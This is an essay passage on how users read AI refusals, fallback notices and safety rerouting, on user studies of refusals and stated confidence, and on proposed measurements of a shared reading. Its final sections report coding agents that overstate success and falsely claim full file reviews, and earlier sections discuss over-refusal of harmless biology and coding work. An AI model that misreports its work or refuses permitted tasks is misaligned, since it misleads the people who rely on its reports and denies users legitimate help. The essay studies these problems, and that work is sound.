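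Suppose *h* is 30% for an engineer at one of these organisations, and the unrestricted model gives a poor answer 20% of the time and the restricted one 80% (the 20% and 80% are invented). Of every 100 requests, 14 get a poor answer from the unrestricted model and 24 from the restricted one. Six of those 24 would have been poor even without the limit, so the limit caused 18 of the 38 poor answers. When she sees a poor answer, there is therefore about a 47% chance that Anthropic caused it on purpose. For a programmer somewhere else, with *h* at 0.03%, the same reasoning gives about 0.1%. He would almost always be wrong to suspect sabotage, but he couldn't confirm that from what he sees on his screen.

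He also had some excuse for suspecting it. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it worse. Once people know that a company has weakened answers without telling users, they may suspect it has done so again whenever they get a bad answer.

This is why the promise of a notice "every time" mattered more than the size of the affected group would suggest, though users can't tell from their own screens whether the company keeps it. Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limit in a document that it knew researchers would read, which it probably wouldn't have done if it meant to deceive them. But it left the limit out of the announcement that most people saw, and that announcement encouraged the inference that the limit made unsafe.

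### The notices after July

Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users were reporting that the model had got worse at basic biology and code.

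Only the safeguard affecting code was new, and the notice didn't distinguish it from the biology one. The version NDTV Profit quotes said the safeguards "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work" and that this let Anthropic offer Mythos-level abilities sooner. Someone writing software to analyse DNA could have triggered either safeguard and would have seen the same notice.

The evidence about reactions consists mostly of screenshots on X. A screenshot can show that a notice appeared for a question about mitochondria, but not how often that happened, because people rarely post the biology questions that went through. The test of 500 health questions described earlier is better evidence that such blocks were common, though it dates from June. Some posts were also angrier than the event warranted. One user complained that Fable 5 had not responded to the mitochondria question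 and accused Anthropic of wanting people "afraid instead of empowered", but according to NDTV Profit, the system gave a basic answer along with the notice.

Users saw a notice that something had been flagged but that the flag was probably a mistake. In at least one case, the notice came with an answer. People still called it a refusal. They read "flagged" first, and a reasonable person might well stop reading there.

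Anthropic has since extended the system to other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes all fallbacks as transparent, with a notice and a label, but the rules differ by model.

| Subject of the blocked request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
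| Dual-use biology, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback for this subject |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback for this subject |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Listed as falling back | Blocked, with no second model | Blocked, with no second model |

A virologist who moves from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 may stop seeing notices about model switches, even though her questions are no safer. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable of the kind of research it worries about and doesn't switch models for biology there. She needs to know which model she is using before she can interpret the lack of a notice.

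Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards partly by using "account trust signals", so one user's results may not be a guide to another's, even on the same model. If a hospital's account gets an answer and a new personal account gets a fallback, the notice may depend on the account as much as on the request. This could be a sensible way to reduce false positives, but the help page doesn't list the signals, and a user who gets the notice will naturally look for the problem in her message.

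### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI has moved some sensitive conversations to reasoning models because it expected them to handle these conversations better. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon make this switch for some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, whichever model the person had selected.

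Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them were attached to, noticed that some of their messages were getting answers in a different style. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said that the system worked message by message, that any switch to another model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

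OpenAI had therefore announced the general practice in advance, so this was quite unlike a secret limit. But a user still had to suspect a switch before she could find out about it. Because OpenAI gave notice only on request, she could infer nothing from the lack of a notice until she had asked, and someone in acute distress is unlikely to stop to ask which model is replying. There is a case for not announcing the switch at such a moment, because a banner about it could feel like an accusation or a rejection. OpenAI could have met that concern with a plain label on the reply or a record in the conversation that she could check later.

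OpenAI's rerouting also meant something different from Anthropic's fallback. Anthropic switches a user from Fable 5 to a less capable model because her request might be dangerous, whereas OpenAI switched users to a model it considered more careful because they might be vulnerable. Many GPT-4o users still experienced this as a loss, because they had chosen GPT-4o for its manner and found the more careful model worse.

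In February 2026, when requests to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex looked like risky cybersecurity work, OpenAI rerouted them to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned in its documentation that legitimate security work might be rerouted too. A security engineer who reads the warning knows this could happen to her requests, but she needs a notice attached to the reply to know whether it happened to a particular one.

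### Conversations that Claude ends

Claude can also end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this ability as an experiment in August 2025, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer apps, partly to protect the model's welfare. Anthropic stressed that it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. But in tests before release, Opus 4 had shown apparent distress when users kept pressing for harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could.

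Anthropic instructed Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or when the user asked it to. Claude was also not to end conversations with people who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user could no longer write in a conversation that Claude had ended, but could start a new one immediately or go back and edit an earlier message. Since the user could continue so easily, ending a conversation makes more sense as a way out of one exchange than as a punishment.

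Users may find the welfare explanation hard to believe, and they can't check it. Anthropic seems to take the idea seriously elsewhere. According to its system card, early prototypes of the hidden limit on Fable 5 caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the underlying model. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress, and the model preferred the visible fallback that replaced it. These findings are better evidence that the company's motive is sincere than evidence about welfare. The welfare evidence is thin because it rests partly on interviews with the model, whose answers, according to the same card, repeatedly included requests that Anthropic not take its self-reports at face value.

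Since November 2026, Anthropic has also ended conversations to enforce a usage rule against sustained cruelty. A closed conversation can now mean either that the model has withdrawn or that the user has broken a rule. The difference matters little to someone who has spent an hour hurling abuse at Claude, because she can accept both explanations. It matters more to a novelist who has spent the evening writing a torturer's lines while Claude played the prisoner. If the conversation ended for Claude's welfare, she can open a new one and approach the scene differently. If it ended to enforce the rule, she may have a violation on her record, and continuing the scene in a new conversation could look like another.

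## How users read refusals, and how their readings are measured

To learn how the novelist took the end of her conversation with Claude, a researcher could ask how much she minded, why she thinks it ended, or what she thinks the ending means to Anthropic. The answers may be largely unrelated. For example, she might be furious and know exactly why it ended, or not mind because she thinks the app crashed.

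These questions measure liking, perceived cause and second-order belief (a belief about what somebody else believes). Developers and users share a reading only if they agree about the cause, and an agreed meaning also requires each side to know what the other thinks. But most research on refusals measures liking. For example, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes the user studies by reporting that users generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation and an alternative.

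### Which refusals people like

An early paper, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical ability and one on requests that its policies restrict. Participants found a brief refusal with no reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

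Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added the user's intent to this kind of experiment. They recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Before each reply, the participant read a request and a motive to imagine having. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or looking for material to turn against some group. The request was worded identically in both cases. GPT-4o had written five replies to each request in advance:

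- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines and offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives vague, general information and never mentions a refusal
- full compliance

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. They liked full compliance best and direct refusals least. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Whether the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most, and the imagined motive made almost no difference overall. In a closer analysis, participants playing a malicious user reacted worse to refusals than those given a harmless purpose, so there was no sign that they accepted refusals as deserved. But they were acting, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm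 that they stayed in role.

People liked partial compliance best, but it is also the refusal they are least likely to recognise as one, because it creates what the researchers call "an illusion of compliance". A user who gets a few vague remarks about her subject may well conclude, wrongly, that the model has no more information. A redirection also offers something general, but it makes the refusal explicit, and people liked it less. That explicitness may explain part of the gap, though the two differ in other ways too.

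Even people who are looking for refusals sometimes disagree about replies like these. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators judged whether replies to XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, were refusals. Each pair of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the replies. The examples of disagreement were cases of partial compliance. In one, a user asked where to take a friend out for dinner, and the model asked to hear more about the friend.

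### Whether the reason matters

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then labelled the replies in 49,938 comparisons. Pasch called a refusal "ethical" if it was made on grounds of safety, law or propriety, and "technical" if it was made for lack of ability or information.

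| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

(Percentages are rounded. The table leaves out answers that came with a disclaimer.)

Technical refusals won 13% of the time against an ordinary answer, and ethical refusals won 4%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for features of the replies such as length, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21.

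Pasch suggests that people may resent a moral judgement more than an admission of inability, but acknowledges that votes don't show why people preferred a reply. Someone who voted against an ethical refusal may have felt judged, thought the model had misread her, or simply wanted what she asked for.

The labels also reflect Pasch's reading of the refusals, not the voters'. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The reply mentions no ethical concern, and under the scheme of Li and colleagues it would count as a refusal with no reason. Pasch inferred the cause from the question, but a voter could have inferred that the model didn't know how to hack computers. The 8% is therefore the success rate of refusals that a researcher read as ethical.

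About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Pasch concludes that people are more forgiving when they can see a good reason to refuse. That may be right, but ties were also more common on flagged prompts (45% against 38%), as one would expect if both models often refused the worst requests. This could also explain the higher win rate, because a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against an answer.

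*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same site, later renamed LMArena, to model how refusals affect the market. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but they also refused more. Weaker open-source models could therefore compete for people with risky requests, so requiring the same moderation for every model could concentrate the market further. The analysis treats a refusal as lowering a model's value to the user. Users who leave because they think the model is forbidden to help would look the same in such data as those who think it is incompetent.

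App reviews show a similar dislike. According to *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 55% of reviews that discussed content policies expressed dissatisfaction with them and 28% were positive. Only 6% of users complained that moderation let too much through, while 23% were frustrated that they couldn't write mature or violent stories. These users at least identified the policy as the cause, but people who didn't already blame a policy wouldn't have written such a complaint.

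### A refusal or a wrong answer

When a model doesn't know something and doesn't refuse, it often gives a false answer. Nahar and colleagues compared refusals and false answers directly in the experiment whose findings on trust were described earlier. The 599 participants were in five groups, which saw different mixes of replies to general-knowledge questions.

| Group | Refusals | True answers | False answers |
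|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Few refusals, no reason given | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Few refusals, reason given | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Many refusals, no reason given | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Many refusals, reason given | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, answers averaged nearly two points more than refusals, and unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but to only 1.41 when there were four, a gain too small to rule out chance.

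Nahar and colleagues stress that participants preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5, and true answers scored about 0.8 higher than false ones, so the false answers must have averaged roughly 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants were choosing between no answer and one they thought might well be right, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a known falsehood to an honest refusal. Preferring a plausible answer to none is reasonable when little depends on it.

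As noted earlier, refusals didn't make participants trust the system's other answers more, or think the system was more confident in them. But the researchers had rotated the refusals across the questions, so the refusals weren't selective, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. Participants would have been wrong to trust those answers more. The result is good evidence that people don't automatically trust a system's answers more because it refuses some questions, but it can't show whether they would learn to if the refusals removed its worst guesses.

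Overall ratings of the system barely differed between the five groups, so people can dislike every refusal they get without thinking less of the system. The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse than other participants at telling its true answers from its false ones, so removing refusals to please them would expose the people most likely to believe false answers to more of them.

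Nahar and colleagues came closest to asking users why they thought an AI had refused when they asked participants to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how confident the AI was. Participants thought it was less confident when it refused. But every refusal began "I'm unable to answer that question" or the same sentence with "I am", and the researchers excluded polarising topics such as politics and religion. Participants therefore had little reason to suspect that a policy was behind the refusals, so the experiment can't show how often people confuse refusals due to policy with refusals due to a lack of knowledge.

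### What people think caused a refusal

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly how they interpreted refusals. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals.

In the survey, professionals and users read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effect on a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful". The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64. This gap is weak evidence of a disagreement because it is small compared with the spread of the ratings (the standard deviations were 1.70 and 1.92) and, with so few people, could easily be chance. The groups also rated different sets of refusals, since users received scenarios that matched their own chatbot use while professionals received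 random ones.

In interviews, Tang and colleagues found that users often read the wording of a refusal as a sign of whether they had done something wrong. One woman said she felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. When a man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the system told him it couldn't give medical advice. He took this to mean that it was no longer on his side, and began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it.

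Yet the same man explained the cause fairly accurately. He said that safeguards have to be built in, but that most users are trying to get help, not to trick the model. Another user knew that a refusal was "just the machine with safety protocols" and still felt "kind of betrayed". Both understood the refusal roughly as a developer would want, but that didn't make it hurt less. A study that measured only whether users liked a refusal would group these two with people who had misunderstood it.

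Users can also prefer a refusal that misleads them about its cause. The woman who had felt shame preferred a message from Replika, a companion app, which said that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. This wording attributes the limit to the system rather than to her, but it was misleading if the real cause was a rule that Replika's makers had no plans to change. She also spoke well of blunt refusals, because she could tell that something she said had triggered the system. She described gentle changes of subject as "camouflaged", and over time they made it harder for her to work out what was going on. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite preference. Hers is one person's view, but she had a long history with chatbots, while their participants rated isolated replies to requests that weren't their own.

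The professionals mostly thought that referring people to human help was the safest response, even though they expected that users could take it as rejection. One predicted that a depressed person would take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that a bare crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up. Users described similar reactions, and one said he felt he was losing a friend. It is hard to judge how well the professionals predicted this, because the interviewers had shown them users' own descriptions of what happened.

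Users' readings can also change over time. Survey participants rated the short-term effect of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. A questionnaire given straight after the refusal, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, would have recorded only his anger.

The cause of a refusal can be hard to judge, even for people who aren't in distress. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl et al., 2024) divides refusals into 16 categories, some for things a model cannot do and others for things it should not do. The paper treats judgements about refusals as inherently ambiguous, so four annotators independently labelled each of 500 refusals and could give a refusal several labels.

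The two coders in the study by Li and colleagues agreed perfectly, but they had practised together and recorded only the reason a reply stated. Ordinary users have no codebook or practice, and they have to guess the reason when a refusal doesn't give one.

### Measuring a shared reading

No published study appears to have put the same signals to developers, deployers and users and asked each group what caused them. The basic measurement would be simple. Suppose that a panel of the developer's staff and a panel of users each sort the same 100 refusals into three causes: the model was unable to help, a policy ruled out the request, or the system made a mistake. Each panel settles on one cause per refusal. (All the numbers are invented.)

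| | Users: unable | Users: policy | Users: mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers: unable** | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| **Developers: policy** | 25 | 30 | 5 | 60 |
| **Developers: mistake** | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The panels agree on 15 + 30 + 4 = 49 refusals, so the observed agreement is 0.49. They would agree on some refusals even if the users labelled at random. The developers chose "unable" for 20% of the refusals and the users chose it for 50%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The same calculation gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% for "policy" and 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% for "mistake". Chance agreement is therefore 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.36.

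Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the panels actually reached:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.49 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, Pasch and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.67 when both sorted replies into five types. A kappa of 0.20 is too low to say that developers and users share a reading.

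The table is more useful than the kappa for deciding what to change. Users attributed 25 of the 60 policy refusals to inability. They may look for a missing tool or wait for a better model, which will also refuse. Users also recognised only 4 of the 20 mistakes. In the other 16 cases, a user who might have got an answer by rewording the question had no reason to try. Overall, users chose "unable" two and a half times as often as developers did. If the refusals said "unable" whatever the cause, this would suggest that the wording misled users.

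Adding a panel of deployers would give three tables, one for each pair of groups. If developers and deployers agreed closely but deployers and users did not, the meaning would probably be getting lost in the message the deployer displays. If developers and deployers disagreed, improving that message wouldn't be enough, because the deployer would be explaining the wrong cause.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one cause is much more common than the others. Suppose that each panel calls 95 of 100 refusals "policy" and 5 "unable", but that they never pick the same 5. They agree on 90 refusals, or 0.90, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. The panels agree that most refusals are policy refusals, but not on which ones are exceptions. Reporting both raw agreement and kappa shows this disagreement and how rarely it arises.

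### Agreement on the wrong cause

Kappa measures agreement between the panels, not their accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both panels attributed the same 20 refusals to inability and the same 80 to policy, giving a kappa of 1. If an audit then found that 30 of the 80 were harmless requests the system had misread, both panels would have been wrong about all 30.

This could easily happen if the refusals included the sentence "This request violates our policy" and everyone believed it. The developer's staff might do no better than the users, since they can't see what the person wanted either. Training people to apply the same definitions could even make matters worse by teaching them to make the same error consistently.

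Comparing two readers' labels doesn't show which reader is right. Pasch examined 50 of the cases where GPT-4 Turbo's label differed from the human one and found the human label correct in 49. Many of the model's errors seem to be clear mistakes, such as labelling a playful "yes" as a refusal. But a single author assigned the original labels, so the check partly measures whether that author's interpretation stayed the same.

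A better study would use refusals whose causes the researchers already knew. They could disconnect an email account and ask the model to search it, or tell a bank's assistant to discuss only banking and then ask it about pasta. For mistaken refusals, they could collect questions that experts had judged harmless but a classifier had blocked. They could then measure each panel's accuracy as well as its level of agreement. For example, scores of 80% for developers and 45% for users would show that users could learn something from developers, while 45% for both would show that the signal itself needed changing.

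Refusals that researchers arrange for a study may not resemble the ones people meet in ordinary use. A real user also knows what she asked and why, so she may spot a mistake that a panel reading a stranger's request would miss. Researchers could reduce these problems by having participants use a working system for their own tasks and asking them, after each refusal, what they think caused it.

### Asking each group to predict the other

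Researchers need a separate question to measure second-order beliefs, which here means what users and developers think about each other's readings. After the panels have sorted the refusals, researchers can ask each user how likely it is that a developer attributed a given refusal to policy, and ask each developer the same about users. Participants should give their own reading first, so that thinking about the other group doesn't alter it.

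People may answer such questions carelessly, or say what they think the researchers want to hear, so it helps to pay for accuracy. The payment rule has to make honesty the best strategy. One that does is to draw a developer at random and pay the user

1 − (*q* − *x*)²

where *q* is the probability she stated and *x* is 1 if that developer chose "policy" and 0 otherwise. If she really believes that the probability is *p*, she should expect to lose *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)² from the full payment of 1. She can't change the first part, and the second is zero only when she states exactly what she believes. With a belief of 60%, she can expect 0.76 if she says 60% but only 0.67 if she exaggerates to 90%.

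The predictions would separate situations that a table of causes can't. Suppose that the researchers test three notices and ask whether each one means "your question is probably harmless, but we blocked it as a precaution". (The figures are again invented.)

| | Developers who say yes | Users who say yes | Users' average prediction for developers | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice A | 90% | 85% | 88% | The reading is shared, and users know it |
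| Notice B | 90% | 85% | 35% | The reading is shared, but users don't know it |
| Notice C | 90% | 30% | 32% | The reading isn't shared, but users think it is |

The biology teacher's case matches notice B. She already understands the block, so she needs evidence of how the company sees her rather than another explanation. With notice C, users feel accused and assume the developer meant to accuse them. If developers also predict that users will take the notice as a precaution, neither side will realize there is a misunderstanding.

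The developers' predictions also matter because developers write the notices. A developer who expects 85% of users to understand a notice, when only 30% do, sees no reason to rewrite it. She may not learn of her mistake from complaints, because people also complain about refusals they understand.

Payment makes people report their beliefs honestly, but a user with no idea what developers think will probably still guess that they think as she does. If most users share the developers' reading, this guess will look like knowledge. The researchers can check for this by including some notices that users and developers read differently. Users who know what developers mean will change their predictions for those notices, while users who are projecting their own reading will get them wrong.

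It also matters whose reading the participants predict. The engineers who built a classifier may regard its blocks as routine precautions, while the staff who review accounts see mainly suspicious cases and take a block more seriously. The teacher fears that somebody will mistake her rewording for a disguise, so she most needs to predict the reviewers' reading.

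## Warnings, stated doubt and models' reports about themselves

Most replies come with no refusal, flag or fallback notice, so readers have to judge them partly by what the model writes about them. The model may write that it is fairly sure, that the user should see a doctor, or that it has finished a task and tested the result. These statements are easy to understand, but readers also need to know how often they are true.

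### Calibration and discrimination

As with the risk scores described earlier, a model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

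A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone find its wrong answers. This happens, for example, when a model is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer. Confidence is only useful for finding wrong answers if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. They measure it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

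### What readers infer from the words

Users normally can't see a model's internal confidence, so they infer it from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the model's confidence and what people infer. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For short-answer trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They then showed each of 301 people in the United States the answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

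With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well.

| Model | Type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

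Participants were also worse calibrated than the models and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this, though not the weak discrimination. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to a better success rate would guess too high.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations to open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied their length. Participants' trust closely followed this wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. The extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A developer who makes answers more thorough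 may therefore make them more convincing without making them easier to check.

The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as when a participant had seen "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Both gaps narrowed. No participant used such a system for long, so the study can't show whether people would learn to rely on the wording or stop noticing it.

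The matched wording also didn't lead participants to better answers of their own. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who can look things up or ask a colleague would probably benefit more from an honest "I am not sure".

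Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models write more confidently than their own probabilities warrant. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may reward persuasive ones. Or, once a model has produced an answer, it may write whatever best fits that answer.

These models are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were still overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Wording that exactly matched a model's internal confidence would therefore still mislead readers, most of all on hard questions, where they are probably least able to notice.

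### Small differences in wording

A developer who wants models to express doubt also has to choose the wording, and phrases with similar meanings can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
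| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "fairly sure" is too large to be. Steyvers and colleagues also note that the task was a simulated trivia game that didn't use real model outputs.

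Readers treated "I'm not sure, maybe it's" almost as a refusal. If a model used that phrase for answers it rated 50% likely to be correct, its users would discard nearly all the correct ones. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether the model's estimate is 50% or 5%. Writers of climate reports face the same problem with phrases like "very likely".

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, which affects how reliable its remaining answers are. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

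| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but when it did answer, it was only about half as likely to be right as the newer model. A user who switched between the two without knowing this would trust o4-mini too much or the newer model too little. Many users would also like the newer, more cautious model less, because people dislike refusals.

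### Warnings on every answer

A standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" is true, but it doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong (the numbers are again invented). If all 1,000 have the notice, an answer with it is 10% likely to be wrong, the same as before the reader saw the notice. If the developer attached the notice to only 200 answers, and 70 of those were wrong, an answer with it would be 35% likely to be wrong, and one without it would be a little under 4% likely to be wrong.

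If people overestimate a model's accuracy across the board, a standing notice might still improve their calibration by lowering their average confidence. It can't improve their discrimination, because it gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A developer may also feel that the notice has put users on guard, while a user who has seen it many times probably takes it as legal small print.

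*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that language models included a medical disclaimer in 26.3% of their responses to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% by 2025. For models that interpret medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

These figures don't show whether the models put disclaimers on the right answers. Patients lost a useful signal if the 26.3% were mostly the dangerous or doubtful cases, but only a general reminder if the models had added disclaimers at random. Either way, a missing disclaimer now means almost nothing, since nearly every medical answer lacks one. A patient who remembers the earlier warnings might take an answer about a lump without one to mean that the model is confident or the lump is harmless.

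The study recommends making disclaimers compulsory in all medical outputs and adapting them to the severity of the case and the type of question. The adaptation matters more, because a disclaimer that never changed would become another standing notice. If one answer included "chest pain like this needs a doctor today" and another only a mild reminder, patients would learn something about their own case.

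### Reports that a task is finished

Agents also report on their own work, and a programmer who hands an agent a long task often reads only its final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the record of what the agent did and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They counted claims that go beyond the evidence as unfaithful, as well as false ones, so the share of reports with a false claim may be lower.

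The researchers also studied cases where an agent admitted a problem after a user challenged it, to see what kinds of claim go wrong. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3% of 339 claims. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the errors came back when the user restarted the server. The new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, so a quick look at the changes would have seemed to confirm its report. Sorting out problems like this took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

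Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the same behaviour under controlled conditions. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unread files. A selection of the models shows how they differed.

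| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Across all twelve models, agents falsely claimed a full review 409 times. They read something from every file in only 366 runs, so even if they claimed a full review in all of those, at least 53% of such claims were false. Grok 4.6 more often failed to mention that it had left material unread than falsely claimed a full review. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

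These tasks were long and tedious, which probably invites skimming, and the result doesn't carry over to every model and task. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, never hid a failure in 36 runs of coding tasks that were impossible without tampering with the tests. Telling whether a report is honest requires reading it together with the log of the model's actions. In an early version of the study, a label based only on the log marked nine runs as false claims of success, but the model had edited the contradictory test in all nine and openly reported doing so.

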